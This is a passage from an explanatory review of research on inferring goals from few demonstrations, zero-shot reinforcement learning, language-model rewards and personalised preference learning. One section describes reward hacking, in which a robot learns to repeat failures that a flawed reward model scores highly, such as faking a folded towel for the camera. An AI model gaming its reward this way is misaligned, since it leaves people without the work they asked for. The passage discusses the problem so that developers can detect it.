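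In a second experiment, Gleave and Habryka tried to combine meta-learning with *adversarial IRL*, which can handle larger problems. In adversarial IRL, one network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and supplies the reward, while the agent learns to behave in ways the network classifies as the expert's. The task was to drive a car up whichever of two hills had the right flag. When that flag was always on the same side, adversarial IRL did well without meta-learning, which left little to improve. When the flag changed sides at random, adversarial IRL failed even with 100 demonstrations, and so did the meta-learned version. Meta-learning searches for a starting point from which the underlying method makes good progress. Here, adversarial IRL made too little progress from any starting point for that search to work.

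### Recognising the task from one demonstration

In the experiments so far, the demonstrations were already grouped by task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents PEMIRL, a method that learns from a mixture of demonstrations without task labels. One network takes a demonstration and summarises the task as a few numbers, m. A second network gives the reward for each state and action, given m. In a maze, for example, m could come to represent the destination's position. To interpret a new demonstration, PEMIRL only has to estimate m, which is far easier than estimating a whole reward function.

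Without further constraints, the reward network could ignore m and learn one reward for all tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore added a term that favours high *mutual information* between m and behaviour, meaning that someone who saw the behaviour should be able to work out m. Removing this term made the results much worse.

They first tested whether PEMIRL could carry out a new task after one demonstration, and it performed about as well as a comparable method that only imitates. They then changed the environment after the demonstration to check whether PEMIRL had found the objective. In the maze, they moved a gap in the barrier to the other side, so the agent had to take a different route to the same destination. The scores below mainly measure distance from the destination, and scores closer to zero are better.

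| | Original maze | Barrier moved |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 |
| Imitation from one demonstration | −6.7 | −28.6 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −7.4 | −28.9 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | not tested | −9.0 |

PEMIRL's own policy and the imitator both failed because they still headed for the old gap. But a new policy trained on the reward PEMIRL had inferred found the new gap. In a similar test, the researchers shortened and disabled the front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored 153, while the expert scored 331 and every other method scored below zero.

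The ant test shows less about learning new goals than about adapting to new conditions, because it had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards. One demonstration only had to show which of the two was meant. The maze gives better evidence, with 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, but these too differed only in where the destination was. The prior reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but the agent still had to learn how to act on the goal it had inferred. Learning to get around the moved barrier took 5.4 million steps of simulated practice, compared with 4 million when the agent received the true reward.

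### Learning features through practice

Collecting demonstrations of earlier tasks can be expensive. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, replaced them with practice in a simulator. Their method, BASIS, first uses ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks whose rewards the designer supplies. As in Abbeel and Ng's work, every reward is a weighted sum of features, but BASIS learns the features from practice:

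reward = φ · w

Here φ holds the features, which all the tasks share, and w holds the weights for a particular task. BASIS also learns *successor features*, ψ, the amount of each feature the agent can expect to collect from now on. The value of an action is then ψ · w.

Suppose the features are red, orange and green fruit. One route leads to two red fruits and one orange, so ψ = (2, 1, 0), and another leads to one red and three orange, so ψ = (1, 3, 0). Someone with preferences w = (0.8, 0.2, 0) values the routes at 1.8 and 1.4 and takes the first. If her preferences were w = (0.2, 0.8, 0), she would value them at 1.2 and 2.6 and take the second. A learner that knows φ and has a good estimate of ψ therefore needs to infer only the three numbers in w from her choice. BASIS starts with the average w from its practice tasks, then adjusts w and ψ to fit the demonstrations.

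Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on fruit picking and two simulated driving tasks. In the earlier fruit-picking tasks, the agent had collected one kind of fruit per task, while the new demonstrator wanted mostly red fruit but also some orange. BASIS surpassed the other methods' final performance with less than a third as many demonstrations, and it predicted the reward better after 100 demonstrations than they did after 1,000. In motorway driving, its error fell below that of any other method after a single demonstration.

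However, not all of these results are few-shot. BASIS did best at fruit picking with 10,000 demonstrations, and even then it scored 15 below the expert's 40. Pretraining also accounted for only part of the gain. A version without it matched or beat the three rival methods at fruit picking and motorway driving, and did badly only in the more complex roundabout task.

The method needs no earlier demonstrations because someone writes down rewards for the practice tasks. That is reasonable for tasks involving fruit, but it requires a designer to specify many objectives so that the system can learn one more from demonstrations. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the practice tasks must be relevant to what the demonstrator will want.

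A prior over goals can also be learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier robot tasks, then adapted it to a new task with a handful of new comparisons. This reduced the feedback needed by a factor of 20 in simulated manipulation tasks.

### A two-part reward

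MandRIL and PEMIRL need access to the environments of the earlier tasks, because they have to work out how an agent with a given reward would behave there. A company may have recordings of robots cleaning hundreds of kitchens but no way to recreate the kitchens. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for this situation. The method uses recorded demonstrations of related tasks, a few demonstrations of the new task, and practice only in the new task's environment.

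The method, MPG, divides the reward into two parts. The first is a network that takes a demonstration and a single step (a state and an action) and estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task would take that step. It trains on correct pairs, where the demonstration and the step come from the same task, and incorrect pairs, where they come from different tasks or the step comes from the agent's own attempts. This lets it learn from the related tasks what generally distinguishes one goal from another.

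In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Annie Xie and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on many tasks so that it could recognise a new goal from a few images of the finished result, such as objects in the right arrangement. During training, the inner step adapted the classifier to a task using only images of success, and the outer step tested it on failures too. Images of the finished result are easy to provide, but they don't show how the person wants the robot to achieve it. Liu and Zhang point out that this work learned a success classifier rather than a reward function.

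A classifier gives little guidance to an agent that has wandered far from anything an expert would do, since every available step then looks equally wrong. The second part of MPG's reward therefore estimates how far the agent is from a state the expert would visit. The full reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

reward = d(s, a) + λ × [p(s) − p(s′)]

where d is the classifier's output, p is the estimated distance and λ sets the weight of the second part. The agent gains when it gets closer and loses when it moves away. If it wanders off and comes back to the same state, these gains and losses cancel, so it can't collect reward by going in circles.

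The network learns p without being given the true distances. It is trained to make p 0 at the demonstrated states and as large as possible everywhere else, but p(s) may exceed p(s′) by at most a small amount ζ whenever the agent has moved from s to s′. At a state 50 steps from the nearest demonstrated state, p can therefore be at most 50ζ. With Liu and Zhang's values, λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, each step closer earns up to 0.1, while the classifier's output is at most 1. A state also counts as demonstrated if the classifier is confident enough that an expert would have been there.

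The tests covered a maze, block stacking and seven robot-arm tasks, with changes in things like the starting position, the objects and the table. MPG received 2 to 25 demonstrations of each new task. It also received 200 demonstrations of each related task, with three related tasks for the maze and blocks and ten for the robot arm. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs. The last column shows the best result from nine other methods on each task.

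| Task | MPG | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 96.0 ± 2.8 |
| Stack blocks | 61.6 ± 19.9 | 25.9 ± 43.9 |
| Open a drawer | 94.1 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 23.0 |
| Lock a door | 57.6 ± 31.8 | 52.0 ± 16.7 |
| Unlock a door | 78.6 ± 22.0 | 61.4 ± 20.1 |
| Slide a plate back | 63.9 ± 23.7 | 35.5 ± 21.4 |
| Open a door | 97.0 ± 1.1 | 50.2 ± 34.1 |
| Pull a lever | 93.2 ± 3.0 | 52.2 ± 45.1 |
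| Press a button behind a wall | 90.5 ± 5.8 | 69.0 ± 25.6 |

MPG averaged 81.2%, which is 24.7 points above the average for the best other method on each task. Many of the intervals are wide, and the difference on the door-locking task could easily be chance. But MPG came first on eight of the nine tasks, even though each comparison was with whichever of nine other methods did best, so its overall advantage is probably real.

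PEMIRL averaged only 11.0% in these tests. This is weak evidence against it, because Liu and Zhang spread its fixed amount of training over all the tasks, although only one counted toward its score. It also started without the initial imitation training that the other methods received. The result does show that preparing for many possible tasks is an inefficient way to learn one.

When the researchers removed the related tasks, MPG's performance usually fell to about its level with the distance part alone. Adding more related tasks didn't always help. In block stacking, success rose as the number of related tasks went from two to four, then levelled off, and in lever pulling the number made almost no difference. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, MPG averaged 85% over five tasks and three standard methods averaged 70%, but Liu and Zhang no longer saw a clear advantage.

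MPG handles harder tasks than the methods of 2018 and 2019 and needs less access to earlier environments. However, its reward changes along with the agent during training, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that it can't be reused to train a new agent from scratch. PEMIRL's reward could be reused this way when the barrier moved. MPG is therefore better evidence that earlier tasks help a robot do what a few demonstrations show than that they help it learn an objective it could pursue under new conditions.

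### How different can the new task be?

With a Gaussian prior, we can calculate when experience stops helping. Suppose a single number describes what a person wants, such as how strongly she dislikes grass. Across earlier tasks, this number varied around an average with standard deviation s. Each demonstration of the new task gives an unbiased estimate of it with variance v, and the learner combines n such estimates with the prior. The prior reduces the expected squared error as long as

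(distance of the new task from the old average)² < 2s² + v/n

The table shows the expected squared error for s = 1 and v = 4.

| Demonstrations | No prior | Prior, new task 1 from the average | Prior, new task 3 from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 5.92 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

With one demonstration, the prior helps if the new task is within about 2.4 standard deviations of the average of the earlier tasks, but with 20 the limit falls to about 1.5. More demonstrations therefore narrow the range of tasks where the prior helps, but they also reduce its effect either way. The prior does the most harm when the task is very unusual and the robot has seen only one demonstration, which is also when a person has the least opportunity to notice that the robot has misunderstood.

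The experiments mostly tested tasks well inside this range. MandRIL is built on the assumption that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Even the new houses in its tests contained familiar types of object, and MandRIL's gain on carrying tasks fell only from 10 points to 8 there. PEMIRL's mazes had new destinations, and BASIS was tested on a new mixture of familiar fruits. MPG learned to open a drawer and a door, and its related tasks came from a pool that included closing a drawer and closing a door. Liu and Zhang require the related demonstrations to come from the same domain and the same agent. None of these studies made the new task gradually less similar to the old ones until the benefit disappeared, so the limit for realistic tasks is unknown.

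I expect the benefit to last when a new task changes the weights on things that mattered in earlier tasks, and to disappear when it depends on something that never mattered before. BASIS learns its features during practice and keeps them fixed when it interprets a demonstrator. If no practice task rewarded handling fruit gently, the features may not record how the agent handles it, in which case no choice of w can express that goal. Bobu and colleagues' coffee-carrying robot also lacked a feature it needed, but the researchers had listed its features and could see which one was missing. MandRIL can still change all of its network's weights, so it may be able to learn a new feature, but its earlier training doesn't help it do so.

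A prior learned from earlier tasks can also be wrong about what people want. The demonstrations in these IRL experiments came from programs that were good at their tasks, whereas human demonstrators have habits and make mistakes. Suppose most of a café's customers order coffee in the evening only because they had it in the morning. A learner that assumes they choose well will learn a prior that customers prefer coffee in the evening, and watching more customers will strengthen that prior.

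## Can a system pursue a new objective with no training on it?

Before it saw any demonstrations of a new task, MandRIL succeeded only about a quarter of the time at best, because it had no information about what the person wanted. Giving the system the objective directly removes that obstacle. Researchers then describe the system as zero-shot, but they use the term for two different abilities. The first is acting well immediately on a new reward function in an environment the system already knows. The second is turning a sentence or a picture into a reward function without training, although an agent usually still has to train on that reward before it can act.

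### Learning the environment before the task

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that a system with unlimited computing resources could act at once on any reward by learning the best behaviour for every possible reward function in advance. But a building with 100 rooms, each worth either 0 or 1, already has about 10³⁰ reward functions, so a practical method has to learn something that is useful for all of them.

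Changing the reward does not change the environment. If we know how often the agent will visit each state after an action, with later visits counting for less, we can calculate the action's value under any new reward by multiplying each state's visit count by its reward and adding the results, as in the earlier example of routes to red and orange fruit.

This is harder in practice because the expected visits depend on what the agent does after that action, which depends on the reward it is pursuing. There are also far too many states to count visits to each.

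*Successor features*, which BASIS used to interpret demonstrations, handle large numbers of states by counting features instead of visits to each state. In the zero-shot version, the expected counts ψ(s, a, z) also depend on the weights z that the agent follows after taking action a in state s. The agent picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. The system trains with randomly chosen weights, so nobody has to supply a reward during training. When someone later supplies one, the system uses ordinary least squares to find the weights that make φ(s) · z match it as closely as possible, then runs the policy it has already learned for those weights.

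*Forward–backward representations* learn the features and the predictions together. They approximate the expected visits to a state s′ as

visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data, and F and B are short lists of numbers. F summarises what is likely to follow an action. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes B as a summary of the possible routes to a state. With a million states, a full table of visits for one policy would have a trillion entries, even if we ignored actions. Touati and colleagues mostly used 50 numbers each for F and B, which comes to 100 million for the same million states.

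To value an action under a new reward r, we multiply the visits to each state by its reward and add up the results. F(s, a, z) is the same in every term of this sum, so we can take it outside:

value of an action ≈ F(s, a, z) · [average of B(s′) × r(s′) over the training data]

The system uses the average in brackets as z, then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the goal is to reach one state, z is B for that state.

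### Which rewards the features can express

Successor features guarantee the best behaviour only if the new reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same condition for the standard least-squares calculation. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that forward–backward representations can in theory handle any reward. Touati and colleagues explain that the representation would need infinitely many numbers to do this in a continuous environment, and that with 50 numbers the guarantee covers only a 50-dimensional family of rewards.

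An agent can pursue the wrong objective even when the user specifies the right one correctly, if its features leave out something the reward depends on. Suppose a fruit-picking agent has features for colour but not for ripeness, and its new reward is 1 for a ripe red fruit and −1 for a rotten one. If half the red fruits are ripe, least squares gives red a weight of 0, and the agent has no reason to pick any. If three quarters are ripe, the weight is 0.5, and the agent picks the rotten ones as readily as the ripe ones.

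A few well-chosen features can represent many goals. On a circular railway with 100 stations, we need only two features, the cosine and sine of a station's angle around the circle, rather than one for each station. For any station we choose, some weighted sum of the two is highest there. In a square maze, the coordinates x and y describe the agent's position completely, but they make poor features for goals. A weighted sum of x and y always increases in one direction, so it can send the agent to an edge but never to the middle.

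Touati and colleagues tested forward–backward representations and ten ways of choosing successor features on 13 tasks, which involved a maze and simulated bodies that had to do things like walk, run and jump. The agents learned from recorded movements with no rewards attached. Forward–backward representations averaged 81% of the score of an agent trained on the same recordings with the task's reward included. The best way of choosing successor features averaged 74%, and the others were inconsistent. The environments were small and had no randomness, so these percentages may not carry over to harder ones.

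Outside the maze, the researchers specified each new task with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. A programmer with a formula for the reward can produce these labels instantly, but someone without one would have to judge each state by eye. A prior over rewards can help that person by reducing the number of labels the system needs.

### Practising on random rewards

In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a system called FRE on reward functions drawn from an explicit prior. A third of these functions rewarded the agent for reaching a random state. Another third were random weighted sums of the agent's readings, such as its speed, with most weights set to zero. The rest were small neural networks with random weights.

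For each reward function, an encoder network compresses 32 states and their rewards into a vector z. A second network must predict the rewards of eight other states from z, which forces the encoder to infer the whole function from a few samples. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train an agent to earn high reward on the random functions, given z. For a new task, the system encodes 32 states labelled with their rewards, and the agent acts on the resulting z.

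The prior can't be completely random, because if each state's reward were independent of the others, 32 samples would give no information about the other states' rewards, as in the oatmeal example. Frans and colleagues also trained versions of FRE on parts of the mixture, with the same total amount of training, and tested them on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The table's columns show which random rewards each version was trained on.

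| Test | Goals only | Weighted sums only | Networks only | Goals and weighted sums | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a place | 66.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| Move in a given direction | 6.6 | 55.5 | −6.6 | 67.1 | 55.2 |
| Collect randomly scattered reward | 23.5 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 21.3 |
| Follow a path | 8.3 | 50.5 | 65.4 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 31.6 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 |

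Practising only on goals gave the best results for reaching places but very poor ones for directions and paths. The full mixture scored 17 points lower on places, but about 49 higher on directions and 55 higher on paths. This is the same trade-off as in the 1,024-goal example, where a more cautious plan took slightly longer to find the favoured goals but found the unusual ones much faster. Adding random networks to the other two kinds of reward hardly changed the average, so more variety in a prior doesn't always help.

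FRE averaged 57 out of 100 across the maze, simulated walkers and a simulated kitchen, compared with 24 for forward–backward representations and 18 for successor features. It used 32 labelled states per task, while the other two methods received 5,120. However, forward–backward representations were better when the task was to move at a certain speed, scoring 64 against 34 for one simulated body and 51 against 20 for another. The methods also used different learning algorithms, so the prior probably explains only part of the overall gap.

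The figure of 32 also depends on which states get labels. If only one state in 10,000 earns a reward, 32 random samples will miss it 99.7% of the time. In training, Frans and colleagues included the goal in the samples for each goal-reaching task, which comes close to specifying it directly. They also gave the encoder extra readings, such as the robot's speed, when the test rewards depended on them. They acknowledge that their choice of prior was somewhat ad hoc.

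### The best features for a given prior

In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) showed mathematically how to train a system for the highest average score under several simple priors. With a *white-noise* prior, each state's reward is independent of the others. A smoother prior makes the rewards of neighbouring states similar, and a sparse one puts rewards at a few random states. None of these priors contains information about what people want, but they can still lead to useful features because the best features also depend on how the environment works.

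A short vector z can't record every detail of a reward function, so many functions have the same z and the agent treats them identically. Ollivier proved that the best policy for each z is the one optimal for the average of those functions. Ramachandran and Amir had found a similar result for a learner that is unsure of the reward. Under the white-noise prior, this average is exactly φ(s) · z, the reward that successor features already use. Researchers who use successor features therefore implicitly assume this prior.

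The best features for a prior can look strange. Suppose a robot can move freely between 100 rooms, each with an independent reward drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but can store only one number about the rewards. If it stores the difference between the total rewards of two halves of the rooms and goes to a room in the better half, it earns only about 0.08 on average, because each total depends little on any single room. If it stores the difference between the rewards of just two rooms and goes to the better one, it earns about 0.56. Ollivier proved that, with one feature and free movement, comparing two states is optimal for any prior of this bell-curve type. The robot then ignores the other 98 rooms, even if the only thing its owner cares about is in one of them.

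Ollivier considers such narrow features a sign that the prior doesn't match the tasks people set. He recommends mixing several priors, though he says it is unknown how far this solves the problem. The FRE results support his advice, since the two mixtures in the table, which both combined goals with weighted sums, did much better on average than any single kind.

### Humanoid robots

Random practice is difficult with a humanoid body, which is unstable and can move in very many ways. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined forward–backward representations with about 29 hours of recorded human movement. Its simulated humanoid, Meta Motivo, learned to act on many values of z while a second network scored how closely its movements resembled the recordings. The values of z came from the recordings, from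 states the humanoid had reached, and from random sampling. The training thus included a prior over tasks and another over how people move.

The researchers then gave Meta Motivo 45 new reward functions for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward. It averaged 61% of the score of specialist agents, each trained from scratch on one of the rewards, and a larger version reached 72%. Working out the policy and running it took about 12 seconds per task. The smaller version was less reliable at reaching particular poses, succeeding 48% of the time compared with 98% for the specialists.

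Fifty people also compared clips of Meta Motivo and the specialists. They judged that the two carried out the rewarded tasks about equally often, even though the specialists scored higher. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialist in 4%. A reward for jumping may not depend on what the arms do, so training on the reward alone doesn't teach an agent to move them naturally. The recordings supplied the expectation of natural movement that the reward function had left out.

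The same expectation hurt performance when a task needed movements unlike the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo struggled with rewards for movements on the ground and sometimes fell or stood up unnaturally. It also couldn't perceive its surroundings or handle objects, so it couldn't pursue rewards that depended on either.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which could follow new rewards, reach poses and imitate movements without retraining. The published reward scores come from simulators. An idealised version with complete information and fixed physics scored 299. A version suitable for the real robot, with limited sensors, scored 222 under varied physics and 207 in a different simulator. Adapting the system to realistic conditions therefore lowered the score by between a quarter and a third.

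The policy in BFM-Zero never pursues the user's reward alone. In training, it maximises

value under the given reward + λ₁ × resemblance to human movement + λ₂ × physical penalties

where the penalties discourage things like pushing a joint to its limit. These last two terms stay the same whatever the user asks for. They are a simple example of built-in objectives, which a designer can use to protect the robot without having to mention its joints in every new reward.

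*P-BFM* (2026) adds perception of the ground, so that one policy can pursue the same reward on different terrain. The policy adjusts the robot's movement to the surface, but someone still has to write the reward that determines what the robot should do.

### Turning words into a reward

Nobody has a formula for judging whether a towel is neatly folded, but a model trained on pictures and text has learned something about what people mean by "neatly folded towel". Researchers have used such models to produce rewards in several ways.

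One early method measures how well a picture matches a sentence. The model CLIP converts both into vectors and gives a picture and its caption similar ones. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this similarity as a reward:

reward = cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the sentence's vector

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A picture of a standing robot may score fairly well for "a kneeling robot" because a robot appears in both. To correct for this, the method can use a second, neutral sentence such as "a robot" and give more weight to the difference between the two sentences. The researchers found that this worked well as long as the underlying model was capable enough. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) similarly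 reports that larger models gave more accurate rewards and that agents trained on those rewards became more capable.

A single picture doesn't show what happened before it. In a picture of a half-open door, a robot could be opening the door or closing it. Later systems therefore also use models that score a whole attempt against the instruction.

*RoboReward* (2026) compared the scores of 22 such models with the correct scores for recorded robot tasks. The researchers' own model, trained specifically to give rewards, had an average error of 0.665. GPT-5 mini came close at 0.691, while GPT-5 had an error of 0.811 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.902. A version of Gemini trained for robotics did no better than the general one, at 0.906. These general models date from 2025, so newer ones may well be more accurate.

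Error varied widely between sets of recordings. On one set, GPT-5's error was 0.310, less than half its overall error. A developer who tested it on that set alone would have overestimated how well it could judge other tasks. GPT-5 mini also did better than GPT-5, so the largest model isn't always the best judge.

A language model can also write the reward as a program. Davidson and colleagues did this with the goals people invented for their ball-launching game, but then had to check and correct the programs. A person can read a program and notice that it gives points for a broken box but none for a ball in the basket. A mistake like this is much harder to find in a neural network that outputs a single score. But a program needs precise inputs, such as the position of the ball, which are easy to get from a simulator and much harder in a real kitchen.

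### When an agent finds the judge's mistakes

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary recordings and still be a bad guide for training, because the agent looks for whatever earns the highest score. Suppose an untrained robot folds a towel correctly in 1 attempt out of 200, and the reward model gives full marks to every correct attempt and to 1% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, about 5 successes and 10 failures get full marks. The reward model scores 99% of the attempts correctly, but two thirds of the attempts the robot learns to repeat are failures.

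Researchers call exploiting such mistakes *reward hacking*. More practice can make it worse if one of the failures, such as holding the towel so that the camera sees only a straight edge, is easier to repeat than real folding. Averaging several scores from the same judge won't help if it makes the same mistake every time. The developer has to look at what the trained robot does rather than rely on the judge's accuracy before training.

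An agent that can act on a given reward immediately has the same weakness, because its speed does not correct errors in the reward. If we gave this judge's scores to a forward–backward system, it would follow the policy it had already learned for the faulty reward, without further training.

### When the instruction is unclear

Rewards from a language or vision model also depend on how someone words the request. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that the same robot movement can receive contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. For example, "put the cup by the sink" and "place the cup next to the sink" might lead to opposite scores, even though the person wants the same thing. A developer can check for this problem by scoring each attempt under several wordings.

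A model could give consistent scores without understanding the person. Suppose someone asks a robot to clear the table, and there is a handwritten letter among the plates. A model trained on human text can probably tell that she doesn't want the plates swept onto the floor. This prior over goals saves her from having to demonstrate or explain the obvious. But other people's writing can't show whether she wants to keep this letter, and neither can any paraphrase of "clear the table".

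Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the letter is rubbish. Throwing it away is worth 1 if it is rubbish and −20 if she wanted it, and leaving it on the table is worth 0. If the model passes on only the most likely reading, the reward for throwing it away is 1, so the robot does. If the model passes on the average reward, that reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the robot leaves the letter on the table.

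Asking her would be better than either. If asking has no downside for her, it is worth 0.9 on average, because the robot could then throw the letter away only when it is rubbish. A standard zero-shot agent has no reason to ask, because it receives a single reward function and treats it as certain. Ollivier says explicitly that the framework assumes the reward is fully known when the agent starts to act. When it isn't, he suggests that methods that keep learning about the task, such as meta-learning, are probably a better choice.

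## How few comparisons does a language model need to learn one person's preferences?

Asking people what they want takes up their time, so an assistant has to learn a lot from a few answers. Developers who train language models on human preferences normally collect comparisons from many people and fit one reward function to all of them, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. This method doesn't learn what each person prefers. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of users who disagree about how detailed an answer should be. If half want detail and half want brevity, the fitted reward function rates both kinds of answer equally, so it can't predict which kind any user will choose.

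Minorities can do even worse. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the fit amounts to a Borda count, which ranks answers by how often they win across the whole population. Each person's choice adds at most one win, however much is at stake for her. A large group with a mild preference can therefore outvote a small group that the result would seriously harm.

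### Each user as a task

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats each user as a separate task, much as the meta-learning methods for robots treated each household chore. The training data only has to record who made each comparison. At each step, the training program picks a user, puts a few of her comparisons in the model's prompt, and trains the model to predict her choice in another comparison. After training on many users, the model has learned what some of a person's choices imply about the rest. A new user's comparisons go into the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

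N comparisons have 2^N possible combinations of answers, so they can separate at most 2^N kinds of user. Four comparisons can separate at most 16 kinds, and eight can separate at most 256. A system would need at least 11 comparisons to tell apart the 1,500 invented people in one of Singh and colleagues' tests.

An assistant can often manage with fewer comparisons, because it doesn't need to distinguish between users who would be happy with the same answer. But it will rarely get close to the limit. Someone who picks a vegan cake over a cream cake will probably also pick lentils over steak, so the second comparison adds much less than a full bit.

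### Training on invented people

To learn how some of a person's choices predict others, a model needs comparisons from many people and several from each person. Public datasets rarely have both. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses two public datasets. PRISM has 1,287 usable participants, with an average of six conversations each. The other has about 3,750 comparisons per person, but only 40 people.

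Singh and colleagues used language models to invent users. Some wanted film and book reviews in a certain tone and length, and others wanted explanations suited to their education. In the largest test, called Roleplay, 1,500 invented people wanted general advice, such as what to cook or where to travel. The researchers generated about 1.38 million examples, using 994,000 for training and development and the rest for testing. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B.

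The invented users had to be varied and consistent. To get variety, the researchers asked a model for several viewpoints on each question and then for an answer from each viewpoint. Consistency was harder, because a short description leaves most preferences open. If it doesn't mention food, for example, the labelling model may choose the vegan recipe in one comparison and the steakhouse in the next. When a description didn't settle a comparison, the program picked an answer at random and added a line to the description to justify it. This made the labels far more predictable, reducing their average uncertainty from that of a 66:34 choice to that of a 97:3 choice.

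Real people are unlikely to be that consistent. A model trained on such consistent users may therefore infer too much from a single answer, as a learner does when its β is too high.

The researchers also tested a two-step version, in which the model first writes a description of the user from her comparisons, then uses it to answer her question. In training, they rewarded the model for descriptions closer to the true one.

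The table shows how often each method's answers beat the original model's in the Roleplay test. A 50% win rate is a tie. The users and questions were new to the trained models.

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The user's comparisons in the prompt, no extra training | 63.2 |
| One model trained on everyone's preferences | 72.4 |
| FSPO, 1 comparison | 65.7 |
| FSPO, 2 comparisons | 69.3 |
| FSPO, 4 comparisons | 72.1 |
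| FSPO, 8 comparisons | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3 |
| Original model, given the true description | 90.9 |

FSPO beat unpersonalised answers 87% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of test. In Roleplay, it did 19 points better than putting the comparisons in the prompt. The gap was smaller for simpler users. When the model had only five levels of education to tell apart, prompting alone won 92.4% of the time and FSPO won 97.8%.

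The second row of the table is the most important baseline for judging personalisation, because that model was trained on everyone's preferences but had no information about the individual. It won 72.4% of the time, and FSPO needed more than four comparisons to do better. Much of FSPO's lead over the original model therefore seems to come from learning what the invented users liked in general, and roughly 10 points from learning about the individual.

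GPT-4o judged these contests after reading the user's description, and it had also helped to generate the data, so a high score may partly show that FSPO learned what GPT-4o predicts such a person wants. The written descriptions also captured less than their win rate suggests. One invented user was a 53-year-old travel blogger with a taste for dark humour. The model described this user as a thoughtful nature-lover who valued human connection, and mentioned neither the blog nor the humour. Still, a user can read and correct a written description, which she can't do with a list of numbers inside a network.

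### The test with real people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people online. Each made nine comparisons, then chose between two answers to each of 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate answers from the dataset 72.3% of the time. The researchers kept the answers similar in length, layout and number of viewpoints, so participants weren't just choosing the longer or neater one.

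A win rate of about 70% after nine comparisons is encouraging, especially for a model trained only on invented people. But the study doesn't show how much the nine comparisons contributed. Neither opponent had learned from the invented users' comparisons to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Participants also weren't shown answers from the general model that won 72.4% of the simulated contests, or from plain prompting with the same nine comparisons. Giving FSPO one participant's comparisons and testing its answers on another participant would have measured the effect directly.

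A smaller test on PRISM provides better evidence because the comparisons came from real people. FSPO predicted new participants' choices with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on everyone's preferences. Both models had learned from preferences, so most of this gap probably comes from knowing about the individual. However, the researchers don't report how many comparisons each prediction used, and predicting a choice is easier than writing an answer the person will like.

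### Summarising a person in a few numbers

Other methods keep a separate summary of each user. In variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues assume that a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers, describes what a user cares about. An *encoder* network reads her comparisons and produces a probability distribution over z. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) describes a version for language models, in which the model turns each pair of answers into vectors and an attention layer combines them. A second network then predicts the reward of any answer, given z. Training maximises

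average log P(her other choices | z) − KL(distribution over z after her comparisons, prior over z)

The KL term penalises movement away from the prior, so z stays close to it unless the comparisons provide enough evidence to move it. The method can also choose which questions to ask, because a wide distribution over z indicates that the user's preferences are still uncertain.

Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models, trained with variational preference learning, did 10 to 25% better than existing ones on language tasks. In Singh and colleagues' Roleplay test, though, the method won only 67.3% of the time, less than the model trained on everyone's preferences. Singh and colleagues developed a rival method, so their test may not show variational preference learning at its best. Their criticism that it had been tested on very few kinds of artificial user is still fair.

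Kobalczyk and colleagues use a *neural process*, which converts each comparison into a vector, averages the vectors, and computes z from the average. It can therefore accept any number of comparisons in any order. They first tested it on numbers between 0 and 1. All users value a number y at y if it is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, half the users value it at 2y and the other half at 1 − y, so the first group wants large numbers and the second avoids them.

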